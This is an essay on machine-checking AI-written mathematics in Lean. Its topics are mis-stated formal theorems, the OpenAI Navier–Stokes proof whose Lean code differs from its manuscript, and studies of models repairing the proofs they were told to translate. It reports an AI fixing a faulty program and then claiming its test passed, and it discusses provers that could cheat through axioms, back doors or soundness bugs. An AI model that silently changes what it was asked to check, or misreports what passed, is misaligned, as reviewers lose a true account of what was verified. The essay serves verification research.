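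Until recently, few people had to worry about this because hardly any modern research could be stated in Lean. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that defining a single modern object, the perfectoid space, took more than 3,000 other definitions. Buzzard (posting as xenaproject, 2023) thought that even stating the main theorems of some of his colleagues' recent papers would be an extremely long project.

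AI systems now write definitions quickly. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can now state far more theorems in Lean, but someone also has to review much more code.

### Is a proof evidence that the statement is right?

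Buzzard writes that "by far the strongest evidence" for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. He doesn't argue for this at length, so the reasoning here is mine.

According to the classification, every finite simple group is on the list. Suppose that a mistake in the definition of the Monster made it describe some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof of it could pass a sound checker. The same is true of any mistake that leaves a group off the list, so Axiom's success is strong evidence that there is no such mistake.

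Some mistakes that make the list too generous are harmless. If a family includes a couple of groups that aren't simple, the theorem is no weaker, because it only concerns simple groups. A loose definition is more dangerous. Suppose that instead of defining the Monster, the code accepted any simple group with the same number of elements. The theorem would still be true, since only one such group exists, but the prover would no longer have to prove its uniqueness. If an entry were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the whole classification would have a one-line proof. Errors of this kind make a proof easier to find, so finding one is no evidence against them.

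How much this matters depends on how the definitions are written. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a human-written Lean statement that defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations. A presentation is a set of generators and equations between them, and it determines exactly one group. A typo in an equation may well define the wrong group, which would leave the right one off the list and make the theorem unprovable. Buzzard's argument is very strong for definitions like these. For looser definitions, someone would also have to prove that each of the 26 entries describes exactly one group, of the known size.

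The argument also depends on mathematicians already believing the classification. If an AI system suddenly proved the Hodge conjecture from those 10,000 lines, it would be sensible to reread them to check that they say what was meant.

### What Aristotle proved about Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In November 2025, news spread that Harmonic's system Aristotle had proved problem 124 in Lean. Boris Alexeev had given Aristotle a statement from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains.

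The problem starts with a set of different bases, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. From each base, one may take any sum of different powers of that base, or nothing. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as the total of such choices. For example, 99 = (9 + 3) + (64 + 16) + 7.

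Erdős asked two versions of the problem, which Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists as separate theorems. In a 1996 paper with three co-authors, the powers of each base d start at dᵏ for some k ≥ 1, which excludes 1, and the bases must have no common factor. In 1997, writing alone, Erdős let the powers start at d⁰ = 1.

Allowing 1 makes the problem easy. Write all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let x be any of them. The powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals over all the bases gives at least

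(x − 1) × [1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)] ≥ x − 1.

Every power on the list is thus at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. If sums of the earlier powers cover every number from 0 to their total T, then adding the next power x, which is at most T + 1, extends the range to T + x without a gap. Repeating this step gives every positive integer. If the powers start at dᵏ instead, the sum of the powers smaller than x can fall short of x − 1 by a fixed amount, so the argument fails.

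In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem Erdős asked in at least one source. He said this was the easier version, similar in difficulty to a competition problem, and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He also wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question in 1997, but called this pure speculation.

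*Formal Conjectures* (2026) acknowledges that the Lean statement also included an unintended extra hypothesis, which could have made the theorem weaker than even the 1997 version. Aristotle's proof happened not to use that hypothesis. DeepMind's page now credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version and names no solver for the harder one.

Hours before Bloom's verdict, Buzzard had asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement. He also noted that the proof was very short, which he thought unlikely for most interesting problems. James Hanson replied that no theorem rules out short proofs of interesting results. Hanson is right, but an unexpectedly short proof is still a good reason to recheck the statement.

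### Mistakes in a collection that people review

Formal Conjectures contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Contributors have nevertheless had to fix 291 statements that did not match what the source meant:

| Kind of mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source, such as by omitting a condition | 140 |
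| Misunderstanding Lean's types or operations | 103 |
| Missing a convention that the source leaves unstated | 23 |
| Following a source that misreports the original problem | 15 |
| Misreading Lean's syntax, such as where brackets go | 9 |
| Following a source with a mathematical error | 1 |

The first, second and fifth rows are translation mistakes and make up 87% of the total. Buzzard's version of Fermat would belong with the 103. A definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd also belongs with them. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition.

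The single mathematical error was in Erdős problem 728. The problem asks for a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, while a + b exceeds n by more than C log n for a given C. Both a and b must also be larger than a given fraction of n. Taking a = b = n, with n large, solves the problem as printed, because both products are then n!n!. The corrected version rules out this solution for large n by also requiring a + b to stay below n + C′ log n, for any chosen C′ greater than C. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a Lean proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, that establishes a logarithmic gap of this kind.

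An audit of 100 statements from an early release, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match the intended meaning. Seven of these differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended. At most two of the weaker statements had a trivial shortcut. In an informal write-up, *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) found that Aristotle proved 97.6% of 823 textbook problems but had stated only 67.3% of them correctly.

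Even a few trivial statements can make up most of a prover's results, because it will succeed on those first. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 supposedly open conjectures are trivial by mistake, and that an AI system proves all of them along with 1% of the other 980. Two-thirds of its roughly 30 results will be worthless. If the system improves and proves 20% of the others, the worthless share drops to 9%.

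DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly attempts the statements in Formal Conjectures, and people who inspect its results mostly find faulty statements. Even when a statement is reasonable, proving or disproving it may not settle the original problem. A later DeepMind system tried all 353 Erdős statements then available and resolved nine, covering seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. In one of the other three, number 741, the word "density" has several meanings. The system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third remains open.

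### Writing the statement before the proof

The best protection against a statement worded to suit the prover is to have someone else write it before the prover starts. Jason Rute argues for this in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). He wants files with agreed statements of open problems, so that tools like Comparator can check a claimed proof against them. This still depends on a trusted party to write the statements.

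Formal Conjectures served this purpose for several major announcements in 2026, because its statements existed before the proofs and could not have been adjusted to suit them. After Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, formal proofs of the collection's statements confirmed both. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also uses the collection's statement, with changes only to imports, notation and similar details.

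Adamczewski and Bloom use the same approach for their benchmark, in which AI systems must prove or disprove 68 conjectures. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Bloom knows the conjectures as well as anyone, so few people could judge the statements better.

When a statement is written before its proof, nobody has chosen its mistakes to help the prover, but it can still be wrong. The statement of Erdős 124 existed before Aristotle proved it and still had a mistake.

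New theorems are harder because usually nobody has stated them in advance. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow distinguishes a famous conjecture from a "random" lemma in a preprint. He thinks an average referee would find it very hard to confirm the lemma's Lean statement, even with a cooperative author. Elliot Glazer thought the best advice for such a referee was probably to consult a Lean expert. Some AI-written papers also come with Lean code that never states the main theorem.

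To make experts more accountable for what they write, Thales (2019) proposed stating the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without its proof and having people stake reputation points on the claims they left unproved. Seven years later, Axiom has the proof, but nobody seems to have vouched for the definitions.

### Testing a statement

Definitions can have tests, much like ordinary software. For the definition of `even` from earlier, one might write:

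```lean
example : ¬ even 3 := by
  rintro ⟨k, hk⟩
  omega
```

This proves that 3 is not even. With the careless definition `n = k`, the test would fail. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 tests and 608 more general facts about its definitions, together making up over a third of the collection. For example, contributors proved what density the collection's definition gives the even numbers.

Tests only catch errors that somebody thought to test for. A theorem that only one object can satisfy, like the two facts about `riemannZeta`, is a much better check. But these theorems are often difficult to prove, and in some areas nobody has formalized the theory they need.

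Another option is to prove that the statement is equivalent to other known forms of the problem. Mathlib, for example, contains proofs that the versions of Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers, integers and fractions are equivalent for each exponent.

It's best to prove that two formal statements of a problem are equivalent while the problem is still open, because the only practical way to do it then is to derive each statement from the other. Once both statements have been proved, they are trivially equivalent, even if they mean different things.

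The easiest test is to ask an AI system to prove the negation. This catches Buzzard's version of Fermat immediately, and it can also expose problems in the source. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918. The draft specified that certain parts of an infinite graph need exactly ℵ₀ colours (ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite size). One of Erdős's papers allowed ℵ₀ or fewer, and the other was ambiguous. The contributors corrected the Lean statement, and Bloom regularly revises the problems on his website after discoveries like this.

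Failing to disprove the formal statement of a hard conjecture is weak evidence that the statement says what was meant. A subtly wrong version of the Hodge conjecture might be just as hard to disprove as the real one.

### Lies, damned lies, and proofs

Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel take up the same problem for software in their January 2026 essay, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*. They work on formal verification and want it to succeed, but reject the idea that a formal proof can't be sloppy. In one example, they gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini fixed the program, tested the fixed version and reported that it passed. A proof about a program can go wrong in the same way if it covers a simplified copy, or if it assumes the program always finishes.

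Under the heading *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, they consider a prover that cheats. It might assume an axiom that the user wouldn't accept, or use a back door. An older proof assistant, ACL2, has a setting that lets users take responsibility for unchecked code, and they use it to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. A prover might also find a soundness bug. Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports about proofs of false statements. Six months before the false Collatz disproof, they couldn't yet name a case where such a bug had helped an AI system mislead anyone, but they expected this to become more likely.

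One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort by its developers, not from any fundamental difficulty, and that proof assistants were still closer to being cheat-proof than other systems. Comparator and the new verified kernels support this view, at least for axioms, back doors and many soundness bugs, but they don't detect a formal statement that doesn't say what was meant.

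The same reader writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are his own and hopefully random. I think this is a good rule, because a random mistake will often make a theorem false or no easier to prove, whereas a system that writes both the statement and the proof can end up with the mistakes that make the proof easiest. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends a similar division of labour, in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question.

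Another reader suggested writing software directly in Lean to avoid translating it. Someone answered that most programmers will keep using Python and TypeScript for the foreseeable future.

Checking that a formal statement says what was meant is probably easier in mathematics than in software. In one of Dougherty and von Hippel's examples, a proof about a nuclear reactor's controller is useful only if the formal description matches a physical reactor, and nobody can prove that in Lean. The zeta function is a mathematical object, so a theorem can show that its formal definition is right, but someone who understands the subject has to choose that theorem and read it. Dougherty and von Hippel consider developing and validating specifications a main route to progress, and in mathematics this takes specialists' time. According to Xena's *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time*, Buzzard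 used a grant to pay a team of postdoctoral researchers, who produced Lean statements of 50 recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

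## Does a Lean proof show that the accompanying paper is right?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and released it as both a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. The Lean code proves a statement that experts had already written for Formal Conjectures, so there was little doubt about which theorem it established. In October, three researchers showed that the Lean proof does not match the manuscript. Both may still be correct, but checking the Lean proof does not show that the manuscript is correct.

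### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Viscosity tends to smooth out motion. The Clay Institute's prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down anyway.

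According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force can set a fluid at rest moving so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches ever thinner. The abstract of OpenAI's manuscript, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, claims this for every positive viscosity.

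This corresponds to statement C of the official problem: for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. OpenAI also claims statement D, a similar result for flows that repeat periodically in space. The result does not settle the case without an outside force, which IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* calls the question that attracts more attention.

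One flow that breaks down does not quite prove statement C, because a different, well-behaved flow might start the same way under the same force. The manuscript therefore includes a uniqueness result (Lemma 10.5) showing that two such flows must have the same velocity.

About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems.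 Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but struggled to read it.

### Proving a theorem and translating a proof

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, an AI system receives a fixed formal statement and a written proof as a guide. It succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of that statement without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, the system has to translate the text itself, including every definition, lemma and argument. Only the second task can show that the written proof is right.

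A system working on the first task can revise its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, but nothing in this loop tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to abandon the mistaken part to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues show this with a small theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, as x = 0 shows: the polynomial equals 1 there and the product equals −1. They asked for the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. Astra returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, which in Lean can look like this:

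```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have kept (x − 1)(x + 1)² in the second line, and Lean would have reported an error there. Formalization can expose a mistake in a written proof only if the translator copies it into Lean.

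Astra also replaced a correct proof with a different one. The written proof diagonalizes a real symmetric matrix A to show that the trace of A² is never negative. Astra skipped that step and wrote the trace as a sum of squares. Astra's proof is shorter and arguably better, but it leaves the original argument unchecked.

### Where the manuscript and the Lean code differ

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The simpler one is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions F that repeat in two directions. The lemma solves the equation Nφ = F, where N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), and limits the size of the solution φ, also written N⁻¹F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are then

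- **Manuscript:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. The Lean theorem is weaker than the manuscript's result because it requires control of five derivatives of F to bound φ itself (m = 0), while the manuscript's result requires four.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, and a larger |k| means finer ripples. Solving the equation can multiply the strength of wave k by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. If F has d bounded derivatives, wave k in F has strength at most about 1/|k|ᵈ. The contribution of wave k to the answer is then at most about

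|k|ᵐ⁺¹⁻ᵈ.

About r pairs k have size close to r, so the contributions from all pairs have a finite sum if the exponent of r is below −2. The manuscript takes d = m + 4, which gives an exponent of −3. The Lean proof takes d = m + 5 because it relies on a general result that needs an exponent of −4. By this count the manuscript's bound looks right, but the Lean theorem does not prove it.

The other mismatch is inside the proof of Lemma 10.5, the uniqueness result. Both versions compare two flows within a region of size R and bound a quantity that involves the difference in their pressures. Let B measure the difference in velocity and A how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The two bounds are

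- **Manuscript:** (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- **Lean:** C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once the manuscript's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but the first terms differ, and the Lean bound does not imply the manuscript's. The arguments also differ, because the manuscript cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case and makes up the difference with another inequality. This was probably a practical choice, since Astra would otherwise have needed a Lean proof of the cited theorem.

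Both comparisons took careful work by hand. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of checking. Astra described each of the two differences in just over three minutes when the researchers asked about the right passage and said they suspected a mistranslation. A model may thus help find mismatches in its own work, though answering a leading question about one lemma is much easier than searching 166 pages.

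The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the manuscript's. According to the same article, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes Hansen as saying "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", though he does not say that it is correct either. The "proof error" in that headline is misleading, because nobody has shown an error in either proof.

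OpenAI gives a plausible answer but concedes the main point, since if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalizations of "the results presented in" the manuscript. That description is accurate for the two main theorems listed there, but a reader could easily take it to include Lemma 8.6, which would be wrong.

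Thomas Hales's team faced the same situation with Kepler's conjecture, and stated openly that they could not vouch for the original text.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example begins with a list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. For some e, an author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

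pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists.

Finding out whether nₑ exists can be extremely hard. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and no program can do this correctly in every case. A deep theorem about polynomial equations shows that, for every program, the list contains a polynomial whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

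Suppose the translator had a magic device that solved the halting problem. The translator could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2, ... in turn, and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program stops on every input, this search never ends, and the translator never learns that nₑ does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works for all e, provided that k is at least 9. With more complicated definitions, they get problems that remain unsolvable even with much stronger devices. This is the basis for their informal claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

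The theorem depends on a demanding definition of success. The translator must always give either a faithful translation or a refusal, and it must never be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues also assume that no faithful translation exists when nₑ does not exist.

That last assumption is debatable. A translator can carry an author's presupposition into Lean without deciding whether it is true. If `B n` means that the equation for n has no solution, there are at least two ways to define nₑ:

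```lean
open Classical

-- silently equals 0 if no such n exists
noncomputable def n_e : ℕ := sInf {n | B n}

-- leaves the missing existence proof visible
noncomputable def n_e' : ℕ := Nat.find (show ∃ n, B n from sorry)
```

Bastounis and colleagues warn about the `sInf` version. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. Lean still sets nₑ to 0, which makes rₑ equal to 1, and the identity compiles. `Nat.find` requires a proof that the number exists. If the translator writes `sorry` in place of that proof, readers can see what the author assumed, and the translator does not have to prove it.

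The theorem also concerns the worst case. It guarantees that any translator will fail on some texts of this kind, but doesn't establish how common they are. Authors who define "the least n such that" normally know that such an n exists, and usually explain why. Similarly, the halting problem rarely troubles programmers, because they can tell that most of the programs they write will stop.

Unless people can solve problems that no algorithm can, human translators would fail on some of the same texts as AI, and so would the peer reviewers whom Bastounis and colleagues want to keep. A translator, human or artificial, can avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "I don't know", but its practical value depends on how often it would have to do so.

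The theorem does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either. Astra needed only a slightly sharper estimate to prove a faithful version of Lemma 8.6, so undecidability was not the obstacle. The proof of the main theorem compiled without that estimate.

Meta's attempt to translate whole textbooks illustrates how hard faithful translation is in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had turned 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and that other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined one book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized. He could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error.

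### What happens when the written proof is altered

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often AI models repair a proof instead of translating it. They took 744 school and competition problems with written proofs, and made 2,637 small edits of three types:

- **Number edits:** changing one number. If 2x + 3 = 17, the next line might become 2x = 16 instead of 2x = 14.
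- **Symbol edits:** reversing one symbol, such as replacing ≤ with ≥ or plus with minus.
- **Deleted steps:** removing the reason for a step but keeping its conclusion.

Seven models then translated the edited statements and proofs into Lean. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, labelled each output "faithful" if it kept the edit, "reverted" if it restored the original, and "unclear" if it did neither. If the edit deleted a step, a faithful output leaves that gap unproved.

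The table shows the percentage of outputs, excluding unclear ones, in which the models kept an edit to the proof. It covers problems from miniF2F, one of the two collections.

| Model | Number edits | Symbol edits | Deleted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3 | 3.6 | 42.6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3 | 8.3 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3 | 7.9 | 25.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1 | 2.6 | 37.1 |
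| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.1 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| ProofFlow | 32.6 | 27.0 | 28.6 |

Across both collections, the first five models kept an average of 6.3% of number and symbol edits. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the only two designed to translate proofs, kept 41.8% and 26.1%, but still reverted most of the edits. In one edited proof, the instruction was to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². The smallest Kimina model scored high on deleted steps mostly because about two-thirds of its outputs counted as faithful had no proof.

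The models kept edits to the theorem's statement more often than edits to the proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept about 80% of statement edits, twice its rate for proof edits. Gui and colleagues think the models tend to write whatever proof fits the statement and the surrounding text, so a wrong number in the middle of a proof disappears.

They also had the unedited problems paraphrased in four ways, giving 3,720 versions including the originals. Rewording alone changed the results. With one style of paraphrase, DeepSeek-Prover's share of fully correct translations on miniF2F rose from 1.2% to 12.7%, while ProofBridge's fell from 21.3% to 17.6%.

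The labels for number and symbol edits seem fairly reliable, since they depend on which value appears in the output. The main weakness is that the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles. A false step cannot compile unless the translator marks it with `sorry`, so the prompts pushed the models toward repairing mistakes. Most of the models are also small, and Gemini-3.1-Pro is no longer Google's strongest. A newer model with instructions to preserve mistakes might do much better. But Astra's repair of the wrong factorization suggests that a stronger model can also repair mistakes when asked for code that compiles.

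A rough calculation shows what this does to Lean's value as a proofreader. Suppose that 20% of written proofs of true theorems contain a mistake, and that a translator keeps 6.3% of the mistakes and repairs the rest. Suppose also that Lean rejects every mistake the translator keeps and accepts everything else. The share of accepted proofs whose written version is wrong is then

(0.20 × 0.937) / (0.20 × 0.937 + 0.80) ≈ 19%.

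Passing Lean's check has barely changed the odds. With ProofBridge's rate of 41.8%, the share falls to about 13%. It would fall to zero only if the translator preserved every mistake.

### What a reader can infer

A reader can be confident in the Navier–Stokes theorem itself. The mismatches don't weaken the case for it, because the kernel never used the manuscript.

The Lean proof gives much less support to the manuscript's argument. It rules out the serious possibility that the manuscript's conclusion is false, and it supports any lemma stated the same way in both. The rest of the 166 pages needs a human reader or a separate check, as it would without the Lean code.

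Even experts can misjudge how such a proof works. Quanta reported at the time of the announcement that OpenAI's solution relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By mid-October, according to IT之家, several groups of experts had told Scientific American that the proof did not seem to follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Lean's kernel could not settle this question because it does not compare one proof with another.

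Later work can safely cite the main theorem, but it can run into trouble if it borrows a step from the proof. A mathematician who needs Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has to check the manuscript's proof of it, because the Lean proof supports only the version with five. An author writing in prose may see that a paper "has a Lean proof" and assume that this covers every numbered result. That mistake is hard to make inside Lean, where a later proof can use only theorems that the library contains. Mathematicians often read a paper for its methods, so the parts they borrow are likely to be ones that the main theorem's correctness does not guarantee.

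Even when a paper is written from the Lean code afterwards, someone has to compare it with the code, because it is still a translation. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* describes a case where many such accounts would need checking. A committee of physicists released the Lean code for OpenAI's Yang–Mills result without the 1,147-page explanation, and within hours other groups began using AI to derive written accounts from the code.

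Comparator already offers a partial remedy. It can check any number of named statements, so a challenge file could include every lemma exactly as the manuscript states it, not only the main theorem. For Lemma 8.6, the file would require four derivatives, and the present Lean theorem would not pass. Somebody would still have to translate the lemmas faithfully, and the arguments connecting them could still differ from those in the Lean proof. But a reader who wanted to use a lemma would know whether Lean had checked that lemma or only a similar one.

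## How much new mathematics is machine-checked at all?

More than half of the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 came without any Lean code, and some of the code that was included does not state the paper's main theorem. By a rough estimate from the published counts, only about 35% to 40% of the papers have their main theorem stated in Lean.

The release was the largest public display of AI-written research mathematics up to that point. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences, and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written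 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the bigger claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s.

### Counting the covered papers

In the Xena post of November 12, Kevin Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, and says that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

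The figures of 325 and 290 do not quite match. The likeliest explanation is that some papers share a theorem, since a family can include several proofs of the same result, but Buzzard does not say how he counted. The share of papers with their main theorem stated in Lean can be estimated either way:

- Starting from 290 theorems: (290 − 38)/722 ≈ 35%.
- Starting from 325 papers: (325 − 38)/722 ≈ 40%.

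Coverage looks better when counted by family instead of by paper, but it is still incomplete. Even if each of the 252 remaining theorems belonged to a different family, 120 of the 372 families, or about a third, would have no main theorem in Lean.

OpenAI's own figure is a little higher. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI released about 50% of the results without full verification. That is closer to the share of papers with no Lean code than to the share whose main theorem is missing from the code.

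No one has fully audited the 35% to 40% either. Buzzard has no reason to think that these proofs will fail his tests for Lean code, but in mid-November he noted that many of the papers had not yet been through all of the tests.

Coverage also seems to vary by field. Buzzard looked at thirty of the papers close to his own work in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven of them relevant and one formally verified. If he meant one of all thirty, coverage in his area was far below average, since a 40% rate would give about twelve, but if he meant one of the seven, the low count could easily be due to chance.

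### Paper 194 and Lech's conjecture

A paper can come with valid Lean code and still have an unchecked main theorem. One example is Paper 194, which contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960.

The conjecture is about multiplicity, a whole number that measures how complicated a shape is at a point. For a curve, one can find it by counting the independent polynomials that remain after discarding everything that vanishes at the point to order n or higher. On a straight line these are 1, x, x², …, xⁿ⁻¹, so there are n of them. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin. On this curve x³ can replace y², which leaves

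1, x, …, xⁿ⁻¹ and y, xy, …, xⁿ⁻²y,

or 2n − 1 in all. The count grows twice as fast as on the line, so the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1. Lech conjectured that for a well-behaved kind of map between two shapes, which mathematicians call flat, the multiplicity at a point is never smaller than the multiplicity at the point it maps to.

OpenAI's paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture without restrictions on dimension or on the number systems involved. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. That corollary is not Lech's conjecture, though he calls it an impressive achievement in its own right.

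The Lean statement is in a folder of challenge files for Comparator. A pass from Comparator would therefore cover Corollary 5.4 and leave the conjecture open. OpenAI never claimed the code went further. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of its formalizations were incomplete and included whatever it had.

### Who is checking the rest

None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew on October 7 had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. According to Fakti, the company found the problems in an internal audit.

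Lean would have made the sign error behind the withdrawals harder to miss. Without a valid Lean proof of the flawed paper's result, the two papers that built on it could have used that result only as an unproved assumption, which `#print axioms` would have listed for both.

The 17 corrected or withdrawn papers make up 2.4% of the release. The share of papers with problems may be higher, since this figure counts only what OpenAI found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects more errors to turn up. He told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have first announced the papers verified in Lean.

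Outside OpenAI, the papers are checked only by people who choose to do so. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming, Infobae reports. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the papers, but the group has not endorsed the results.

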